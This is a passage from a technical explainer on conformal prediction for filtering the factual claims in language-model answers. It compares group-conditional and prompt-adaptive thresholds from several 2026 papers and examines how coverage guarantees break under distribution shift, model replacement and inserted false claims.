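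For a topic that makes up 0.5% of prompts, a random sample would have to contain 20,000 prompts to include 100 on that topic. If the groups don't overlap and have separate thresholds, developers can instead collect extra prompts on the rare topic, because each threshold requires only that calibration cases and new cases within its group are exchangeable. But extra calibration data only make the threshold more accurate. If the model is unreliable on the topic, filtering with an accurate threshold will still delete most of its output.

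The developer also has to name the groups before looking at the calibration answers. A developer who notices that the filter fails on questions about pregnancy and adds a group for them needs new calibration data for the guarantee to apply to that group. Until then, these questions are covered only as part of larger groups. If they make up 10% of vaccine questions, the filter could fail on all of them and still meet a 90% target for vaccines. Barber and colleagues' result implies that protecting all groups at once would require a far stricter filter, so the developer can't avoid the problem that way.

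Cherian and colleagues illustrate the level-adaptive method with the question of how often people need a shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that the vaccine is for adults aged 50 and over, and that people need it once in their lives, in two doses two to six months apart. It also recommended asking a healthcare provider. The fixed-level filter removed almost all of this answer at a confidence level of 90%. The level-adaptive method, which also used the learned scorer, kept almost all of it at a confidence level of 63%.

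Since the second filter changed so little, the 63% is mostly an estimate of how often the model's unedited answers to such questions are entirely right. There is still a 37% chance that at least one of the remaining claims is unsupported, and the filter doesn't indicate which one. The error could be in the interval between doses or in something trivial. A patient deciding when to book the second dose would have to check every claim, with or without the filter.

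The confidence level is more useful to an organization that handles many questions. It could send out answers with a confidence level of at least 80% and pass the rest, including the shingles answer, to a pharmacist. If F includes indicators for the intervals, the guarantee applies to the answers the organization sends out, and their average success rate equals their average confidence level.

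## Thresholds that change with the prompt: three methods from 2026

Three methods from early 2026 also replace the shared threshold with one that varies by prompt. Their theorems provide different guarantees, and one provides none for any particular group.

### Two prompt types with one threshold

Suppose a medical service receives questions about common and rare medicines equally often. It filters the claims in its answers and aims for 90% of answers to contain no false claim. The table shows the effect of each threshold.

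| Threshold | Common: answers with no false claim | Common: claims kept | Rare: answers with no false claim | Rare: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 98% | 60% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 99% | 45% | 90% | 30% |

A shared threshold of 0.70 meets the target, since 98% and 82% average 90%. But people who ask about rare medicines get a false claim in 18% of answers, compared with 2% for people who ask about common ones.

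Separate calibration would set the threshold at 0.50 for common medicines and 0.80 for rare ones, and 90% of answers of each type would then contain no false claims. Answers about common medicines would keep 75% of their claims instead of 60%, and answers about rare medicines would keep 30% instead of 45%. In 1,000 answers of each type, a total of 200 would contain a false claim under either method. Separate thresholds would change how many of these are about common medicines from 20 to 100, and how many are about rare medicines from 180 to 100.

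In this example, average retention is 52.5% with either approach. It would rise if more claims about common medicines scored between 0.50 and 0.70, and fall if more claims about rare medicines scored between 0.70 and 0.80.

Separate thresholds also raise the failure rate for answers about common medicines from 2% to 10%. A service can avoid this by keeping the threshold at 0.70 for common medicines and using 0.80 only for rare ones, but average retention then drops to 45%.

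### Conditional Factuality Control: a fitted threshold for sets of answers

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the fitted threshold of Gibbs and colleagues to sets of sampled answers. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control, dates from March 2026 and works as follows:

1. The model draws several answers to each prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, where lower is better.
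2. For each calibration prompt, the developer records the lowest score of any correct answer. A threshold at or above this value puts a correct answer in the set.
3. The developer fits these values as a function of chosen features of the prompt and its samples. The fit includes a trial value for the new prompt, as in conditional conformal prediction.
4. The system returns every answer to the new prompt that scores at or below the fitted threshold.

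For grade-school math problems, the main feature T is the average score of five sampled answers, and the threshold has the form a + bT + cT². A high average suggests a hard problem, so the threshold is more lenient.

Let F be the class of all weighted sums of the features. For exchangeable prompts and any finite number of calibration cases, the main theorem is

E[ f(X) × 1{set contains a correct answer} ] / E[ f(X) ] ≥ 1 − α,

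for every f in F that is never negative and has a positive average. "Conditional" here means that coverage holds under every reweighting of prompts that F allows. The quadratic in T contains no group indicators, so good coverage within bands of difficulty is an experimental result.

The theorem's guarantee also requires the threshold to stay below 1 on prompts without any correct sample, but the paper doesn't state this condition. Ye and colleagues give such prompts a value of 1, and their proof counts them as successes if the threshold reaches 1.

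A second version adds a calibration-conditional guarantee, which averages over all prompts and does not hold for each group separately. This guarantee requires independent cases, bounded features, scores with a continuous distribution, and a penalty that pulls the fitted coefficients toward zero. The developer also has to lower α by a margin that shrinks like √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof of this version has a gap because it takes the average coverage from the main theorem, whose argument doesn't account for the penalty. A penalty that lowers the threshold can reduce coverage. The synthetic experiments also use δ = 0.90, which gives a confidence of only 10% by the theorem's definition.

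Asymptotically, the fitted threshold gives sets no larger on average than a single threshold does, provided that it converges to the ideal threshold for every prompt. This result also assumes that an extra point of coverage adds no more answers to the set on a hard prompt than on an easy one, which is doubtful even for the paper's synthetic data. At a 90% target, the average set had 15.5 answers with the fitted threshold and 16.7 with a single threshold, but at an 80% target it had 10.4 with the fitted threshold and 9.3 with a single one. The fitted threshold gave larger sets at all seven targets below 90%.

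The table compares the fitted threshold with a single threshold. The synthetic test used 10,000 prompts for calibration and 10,000 for testing. Llama-3-8B answered the math problems (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), and Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the image captions (Flickr8k).

| Data | Target | Answers drawn | Coverage in the worst group: single → fitted | Average set size: single → fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
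| Synthetic | 90% | 50 | 57% → 89% | 16.7 → 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 5 | 56% → 86% | 4.4 → 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | 80% | up to 20 | 65% → 76% | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Flickr8k | 97% | up to 2 | 85% → 95% | 1.8 → 1.3 |

These figures are for the complete sets, to which the theorem applies. The paper's main version cuts off each set after its best-scored answer, which can remove the only correct answer. On TriviaQA, this lowered overall coverage to 76%, below the 80% target.

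The worst group improved on every dataset, but on GSM8K at this target, the simpler rule of returning only the best-scored of the five answers did better. It gave a correct answer 96% of the time overall and 87% in the worst group. The single threshold needed 4.4 answers per set, probably because a score that was good on one problem could be poor on another.

Another weakness of the TriviaQA groups is that Ye and colleagues used the calibration questions to decide where the "hard" group begins and chose the features after comparing several options. The theorem assumes that the features are fixed beforehand.

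### Multi-model adaptive conformal inference: a threshold for each group

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (February 2026) describes MACI, a method that returns one filtered answer. The developer calibrates each group of prompts separately, so the threshold depends on a prompt only through its group.

MACI also changes how the filter uses the scores. Three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the system takes a weighted average of their estimates. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities in turn, stopping before the product falls below the threshold. (A random choice sometimes admits one more claim.)

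Suppose four claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.41, so a threshold of 0.70 keeps the first two claims. If the probabilities were exact and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true. Neither condition holds in practice, and calibration corrects for this. Unlike the ordinary claim filter, this rule can shorten an answer that has many slightly doubtful claims, even if none is very doubtful.

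For exchangeable cases, the theorem is

P(every kept claim is true | prompt and answer in group k) ≥ 1 − α, for every group k that can occur.

The guarantee holds in finite samples for any scorer, as long as the developer sets the models' weights on separate data. "Conditional" means within one of the listed groups. For a group with n calibration cases, the proof uses the usual rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, but the printed algorithm uses ⌈n(1−α)⌉. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, the algorithm's rank lowers average coverage from 90.1% to 89.1%, below the 90% target.

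A separate theorem concerns retention. It bounds the difference between the share of claims kept with estimated probabilities and the share kept with exact ones. The bound is proportional to

(mean squared error of the estimates)^(β/(β+2)),

where β is larger when few claims have a true probability near the threshold. With β = 1, the error must fall to an eighth of its size to halve the bound. The proof covers a simpler filter that compares each claim with a fixed threshold, so MACI's own retention is an experimental result.

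The experiments used 2,000 examples from each dataset, 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated each test 30 times. The medical answers and biographies come from Cherian and colleagues' collections of GPT-3.5-Turbo answers. One grouping sorts answers by a risk index, which rises with features such as length, numbers and words like "always". Another sorts biographies by the number of visits to the person's Wikipedia page. The table gives results for a target of 80%.

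| Group | Coverage: single threshold → MACI | Claims kept: single threshold → MACI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, high risk | 73% → 80% | 6% → 64% |
| Biographies, medium page visits | 84% → 81% | 2% → 46% |
| Biographies, high page visits | 85% → 81% | 2% → 51% |

Most of the gain in retention must come from the new scores and the product rule rather than from separate thresholds. Coverage had to rise in the high-risk medical group, and a stricter threshold on the old scores would have kept less than 6% of the claims. When every method used the same frequency score in a further test, MACI still kept the most text, so the product rule seems to help by itself.

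MACI's baseline, a single-threshold filter, is also unusually weak. At a 90% target, it kept 2% of the medical claims, while MACI kept 50%. Cherian and colleagues had kept about 24% with a fixed threshold on answers from the same collection.

On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists with claims judged by specialists, the single-threshold baseline's coverage was 91% at targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. A correctly calibrated filter can't average 91% when the target is 95%, so the baseline must be faulty at that target. MACI's overall coverage was within one percentage point of all three targets.

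### Adaptive conformal factuality: a threshold predicted from the prompt

A service's operators may not know which group a prompt belongs to. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, from April 2026, presents a method that needs no groups. It predicts a threshold from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and again outputs one filtered answer.

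The scorer measures uncertainty, so the relevant value for each judged answer is the lowest score among its false claims. The developer trains a small neural network on part of the judged data to estimate this value for each prompt x. The estimate, τ(x), is meant to be low enough that the actual value should exceed it for about a share 1 − α of similar answers. On the remaining data, the developer divides each actual value by its estimate and uses these ratios to calibrate a single multiplier q. The system keeps a claim if its score is at most q × τ(x). If q is 0.9, a prompt with τ = 0.5 has a threshold of 0.45, and one with τ = 0.2 has a threshold of 0.18.

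The theorem is

1 − α ≤ P(every kept claim is true) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where n is the number of cases used to calibrate q. It assumes exchangeable cases, positive predictions, no ties among the divided values, and an α of at least 1/(n+1). The bound holds in finite samples however poor the predictions are, but it is only marginal. If the network gave lenient thresholds to hard prompts and strict ones to easy prompts, coverage by category would get worse and the theorem would still hold. "Conditional" coverage in this paper is something the researchers measure, without a guarantee for any category or prompt.

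They generated 300 answers in each of eight categories with every model they tested, and GPT-4o labeled the claims. They repeated the experiments 100 times, using 30% of the answers to train the predictor, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test.

The first comparison used only the Inventions and Landmarks categories, with answers from Mistral 7B. Both methods met the targets on the two categories combined. The single threshold gave too much coverage on Inventions and too little on Landmarks, while the adaptive one stayed close to the target on both. The table gives results for these two categories when the researchers calibrated on all eight categories, with a target of 80%. It also includes the Artworks category for Gemma-3 12B, where the single threshold did worst.

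| Category and model | Coverage: single | Adaptive | Separate by category | Claims kept: single | Adaptive | Separate by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions, Mistral 7B | 86% | 81% | 80% | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| Landmarks, Mistral 7B | 73% | 79% | 80% | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| Artworks, Gemma-3 12B | 65% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 11% | 12% |

As with the two kinds of medicine, the adaptive threshold moved errors and deletions between categories without changing the total much. Both methods left Mistral's answers with 3.7 claims on average and deleted about 82% of the true claims, so a more flexible threshold did little to make up for a weak scorer.

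The adaptive method's average coverage by category was much closer to the target. For Mistral, the mean deviation over the eight categories fell from 3.6 points to 0.9. But these are averages over 100 splits, and coverage in each category varied between splits by about 5 to 6 points with the adaptive method, compared with 3 to 4 without it.

Combining these deviations and spreads gives a typical error for a single split, calculated as the root mean square over the categories. For Mistral, this error is 5.5 points with the single threshold and 5.8 with the adaptive one, so the adaptive method had no advantage in a typical split. For Gemma, whose categories differed more, the adaptive method reduced the error from 8.4 points to 5.9. Separate thresholds gave an error of about 5 points for both models. Some of the error is test noise, because each split had only about 90 test answers per category.

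### When measured coverage is enough

A developer with a marginal guarantee can check the released system's performance on a particular group by testing it on fresh answers from that group. If 73 of 90 answers about landmarks contain no false claim, the measured rate is 81%, but the 95% lower bound on the true rate is only about 73%. If 810 of 1,000 answers contain no false claim, the measured rate is the same, but the lower bound is about 79%. An average over many recalibrations can't replace this test, because it measures the method's overall performance and not that of the one threshold in use.

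A marginal guarantee and a large enough test of this kind are sufficient if the threshold stays fixed and the developer chose the group before seeing the results. The test has one advantage over a group guarantee because it doesn't average over calibration sets. It also works for groups that the system can't recognize when it runs. For example, a survey can record whether test questions came from patients or nurses, even if the service never knows this about its users. An organization that cares only about its total number of errors may not need equal coverage across groups.

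The group guarantee itself is necessary when a developer recalibrates often, such as after every model update, and can't test each group again before release. The guarantee still holds on average across the new thresholds. People who use the service for only one kind of question also need it. A pharmacist who handles only rare medicines doesn't benefit from the 98% success rate on common ones, and measuring the 82% rate on her questions accurately doesn't raise it. If the service can recognize her questions, 200 judged answers to them are enough to set a separate threshold with coverage of 90%, give or take about two points.

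## Using a guarantee away from the conditions it was calibrated in

The pharmacist's threshold keeps its 90% success rate only while her questions and the system that answers them stay as they were when someone judged the 200 answers. The proofs all assume that the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases. If that stops being true, she can't tell from the output, because the filter still deletes claims and the screen still shows 90%.

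### What has to stay the same

Five things have to match between calibration and use:

- The source of prompts. A threshold calibrated on exam questions has no guarantee for questions from patients. Mohri and Hashimoto's own example of how their guarantee may fail is a drastic change in the inputs.
- The model and its sampling settings. A new version makes different mistakes, and a setting that makes the output more random changes how often the old mistakes occur.
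- The scorer, along with any program that splits answers into claims. If the scorer counts how many of five new answers support a claim, switching to ten answers changes the scale, and the old threshold becomes too lenient.
- The surrounding context, which is everything in the model's input besides the question, such as instructions and retrieved passages. In tests of models that could see other models' answers, Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage calibrated at 90% fell to about 74% when the others agreed on a wrong answer.
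- One independent prompt at a time, not successive turns of a conversation.

Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude multi-turn dialogue and distribution shift (any change in the distribution of cases between calibration and use). A developer could treat a whole conversation as one case and count it as a failure if any turn contains an error. But what a user writes next depends on what the filter left in the previous answer, so each threshold would lead to different conversations, and judging a stored set of them wouldn't be enough to calibrate the threshold.

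Some changes do no harm. For a claim filter, the rank argument requires only that the highest score among an answer's false claims stay comparable. If a new model makes fewer errors and its false claims get the same scores as before, the failure rate drops below α. But a developer can't tell whether the rate has risen or fallen without judging new answers.

### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose 90% of a service's prompts are easy and 10% are hard. With one shared threshold, 4% of the easy ones and 64% of the hard ones fail. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10, as promised. Then specialists start to use the service, and half of the prompts are hard. The failure rate becomes

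0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34.

The model, the scorer and the threshold are the same as before, and so are the failure rates for easy and for hard prompts. Only the mix of easy and hard prompts has changed. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of hard prompts raises the overall failure rate by six percentage points.

A group-conditional guarantee would still hold after this change. If easy and hard prompts each fail 10% of the time, any mix of the two fails 10% of the time. But as with the rare medicines, people with hard prompts would get shorter answers as a result.

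The same reasoning extends to the weighted guarantees of Gibbs and colleagues. A shift multiplies the frequency of each prompt by some ratio r(X), which in this example is 5/9 for easy prompts and 5 for hard ones. If r belongs to the class of functions F, the success rate after the shift is still 1 − α. Cherian and colleagues therefore claim validity for a class of shifts specified in advance and leave other kinds to further research. Those other kinds include changes within a group. If half the hard prompts are about old medicines, with a 2% failure rate, and half are about new ones, with an 18% failure rate, the group as a whole meets a 10% target. But if all the hard prompts were about new medicines, its failure rate would be 18%.

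A developer who can't recognize the groups can still assume a limit on the shift. If no kind of prompt becomes more than five times as common as it was in calibration, the failure rate can't rise more than fivefold. In the example, that limits the failure rate to 50%, and the actual rate is 34%. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% under every such shift, the developer has to calibrate at 2%, which removes much more text.

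### Weighting the calibration cases

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, the old calibration set may still be usable. In weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, each calibration case gets a weight rᵢ. This is the likelihood ratio, or how common such a prompt is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. Case i then has the share

rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₙ + r_new)

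of the total weight. The new prompt's own share goes to a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 easy and 100 hard cases, and the mix changes to half easy and half hard. Each easy case then has a weight of 5/9 and each hard case a weight of 5, so each group has a total weight of 500. A new hard prompt adds 5 to the total, which puts 0.5% of the weight at infinity. The threshold becomes less stable because the 100 hard cases now carry half the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σrᵢ)²/Σrᵢ², the 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones.

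With only nine easy calibration cases and one hard one, the calibration weights sum to 10. A new hard prompt adds a weight of 5 at infinity, a third of the new total. That share exceeds α = 0.1, so the threshold is infinite and a claim filter deletes the whole answer.

The theorem gives a marginal guarantee of 1 − α for the new mix if the ratio is known and the distribution of right answers for any given prompt is the same as before. Statisticians call a change that meets the second condition covariate shift. The second condition fails if a health authority revises the recommended interval between two doses of a vaccine, because the right answer to the same question changes. Weighting prompts also does not correct for replacing the model, because the new model answers the same prompts differently.

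The first assumption is the harder one to meet for free text. A developer can train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. With equal numbers of both, a prompt with an 80% predicted probability of being new gets a ratio of 4. But text has so many features that a classifier may separate the two sets almost perfectly, which makes the ratios near zero or enormous. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that learning ratios directly from the inputs was difficult in all its experiments, and that learning them from the scores worked better. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that error in an estimated ratio nullifies the guarantee.

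Estimated weights can work well when the shift is simple. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) reports a test on recorded robot movements, with a coverage target of 90% and a shift of controlled strength. As the shift grew, coverage under ordinary calibration fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0%. Weighting by a learned ratio raised the last figure by 35.9 points, to about 91%, but widened the prediction regions. The learned ratio was nearly identical to the true one in that test, and such a close match seems unlikely for prompts from a changing public.

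### A bound on the coverage lost

A developer often suspects that conditions have changed without knowing how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, also weight the calibration cases, but they fix the weights in advance, between 0 and 1, according to how far they trust each case to resemble the new one. They then bound the damage from whatever mismatch remains:

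P(success) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ × d(S, Sⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

S is the list of all n+1 scores in order, and Sⁱ is the same list with the new score and the i-th score swapped. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two scores doesn't change the distribution of the list, so every distance is zero and the guarantee stays at 1 − α. This is an advantage over using likelihood ratios, because badly estimated ratios can invalidate a guarantee that would have held without them.

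The bound holds for any data, but it can be very loose. When the mix changes from 90/10 to 50/50, the distance between an old case and a new one is 0.4. Barber and colleagues show that, for independent cases, a swap then has a distance of at most 2 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.64. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 64 points, while the actual loss is 24. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of 40 points, because once the threshold is fixed, the probability of failure can't change by more than the 0.4 distance between an old case and a new one.

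The weights are most useful when conditions drift slowly. Suppose the most recent case has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. If the distribution shifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one case to the next, coverage falls by at most two percentage points. But the threshold is about as noisy as one from 200 equally weighted cases, however long the record is.

If the last sudden change happened k cases ago, the loss with these weights is at most 0.99^k, which is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. Decaying weights are useful when the time of the change is unknown. A developer who knows when the change happened, for example because she replaced the model herself, does better to discard the older cases and calibrate on the 100 new ones, with no loss.

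Barber and colleagues tested the ordinary and weighted methods on a record of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of the actual values and the weighted method covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the record at random, which makes it exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so its earlier shortfall came from changes over time.

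Nobody can calculate the distances in the bound from the data, so choosing the weights requires judging which cases are similar. Setting all the weights to zero removes the loss but makes the threshold infinite. If the new cases are nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Another approach, from Gibbs and Candès in 2021, raises or lowers the nominal error level after each outcome, based on coverage so far. This requires someone to judge the answers soon after the system gives them.

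### Tests of language models on new text and new topics

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) applies the bound to single tokens. At each step, the method finds the 100 stored calibration steps whose internal model states are most similar to the current one, gives closer ones more weight, and computes a new threshold from them. The models had 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

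In translation into English, the token sets contained the reference token 82.5% to 91.3% of the time, and only one of the twelve figures was above 90%. After calibration on Wikipedia, coverage on web text was 93.5% to 96.9%. The sets held between 15% and 59% of the vocabulary, far too many tokens to read. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that their weights depend on the data, which departs from the original proof. They also measured coverage by feeding the model the reference text up to each token. A model in use continues from its own output, including its mistakes, so the measured coverage doesn't carry over to that case.

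A change of topic alone can lower coverage. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated on multiple-choice questions from one subject in the MMLU benchmark and tested on questions from another. They did this for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and for 16 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. With a 90% target, every model had coverage well below the target on some pairs, and several models were below it on more than half.

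Their remedy estimates likelihood ratios from embeddings of the questions instead of the raw text. It also replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual prompt can't make the threshold infinite. Median coverage rose for every model, and the sets grew modestly. Replacing the weight gives up the exact weighted guarantee and leaves a bound like that of Barber and colleagues, with a loss that can't be calculated without judged answers from the new subject. Lin and colleagues show that the loss is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. That is plausible for two algebra questions but less so for biographies, where prompts about an obscure chemist and a famous one may have similar embeddings and very different error rates. The method also needs a batch of prompts from the new subject before it can set a threshold.

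Shift is even harder to handle when a system may abstain, because an operator usually wants a minimum share of prompts answered as well as a limit on errors among the answers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study shifts in which no prompt's frequency is multiplied by more than a fixed factor. They prove that if the weights are unknown, no procedure can reliably certify both the minimum share and the error limit for all such shifts, however much data it has. Calibrating at a stricter level, as in the example with a factor of five, doesn't solve this because it makes the system answer fewer prompts.

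In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified both guarantees in 583 when given the true weights, but in only 8 when it estimated them under a simplified model of the shift. It made no false certifications in either case. When calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and applied to questions about news articles, the method certified nothing.

### A replaced model and inserted errors

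Chen and colleagues tested the claim filter by calibrating it on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 cases and applying the resulting threshold to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For comparison, they also calibrated it on 50 of Qwen's own answers. With the GPT-4 cases, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest on math problems. Some scorers that check claims against a source text still met the target, but they kept few true claims, and the pattern changed when the researchers switched to Llama or SmolLM2 models.

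Part of the drop may come from the change in grader rather than the model, since people labeled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5 nano labeled the new ones. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, the success rate also varies by about four points from one calibration set to the next, which makes small shortfalls hard to interpret.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues kept the calibration set but replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with false ones that GPT-5 nano had written to sound like the model's own mistakes. They call these false claims distractors, a word that more often refers to misleading documents in the prompt. The share of fully correct outputs dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew.

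The random scorer from the section on claim filtering helps explain why. With two false claims in ten and α = 0.1, the threshold was about 0.95, and both false claims fell below it 90% of the time. With four false claims in ten, all four fall below the same threshold only 0.9², or 81%, of the time. The failure rate rises from 10% to 19%, although the scorer works the same way as before. Recalibrating on answers with four false claims restores the 90% rate but raises the threshold to about 0.974, which increases the share of empty outputs from 59% to 77%.

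Chen and colleagues found the same tradeoff with real scorers. They tested biographies in which they had replaced 25% of the claims with false ones. Calibrating on answers with the same share of false claims restored the target success rate but produced many more empty outputs. When they calibrated on answers with only 10% of claims replaced, the success rate stayed far below the target. A developer preparing for such errors therefore has to guess how common they will be, and if the guess is too low, the success rate falls below the promised one.
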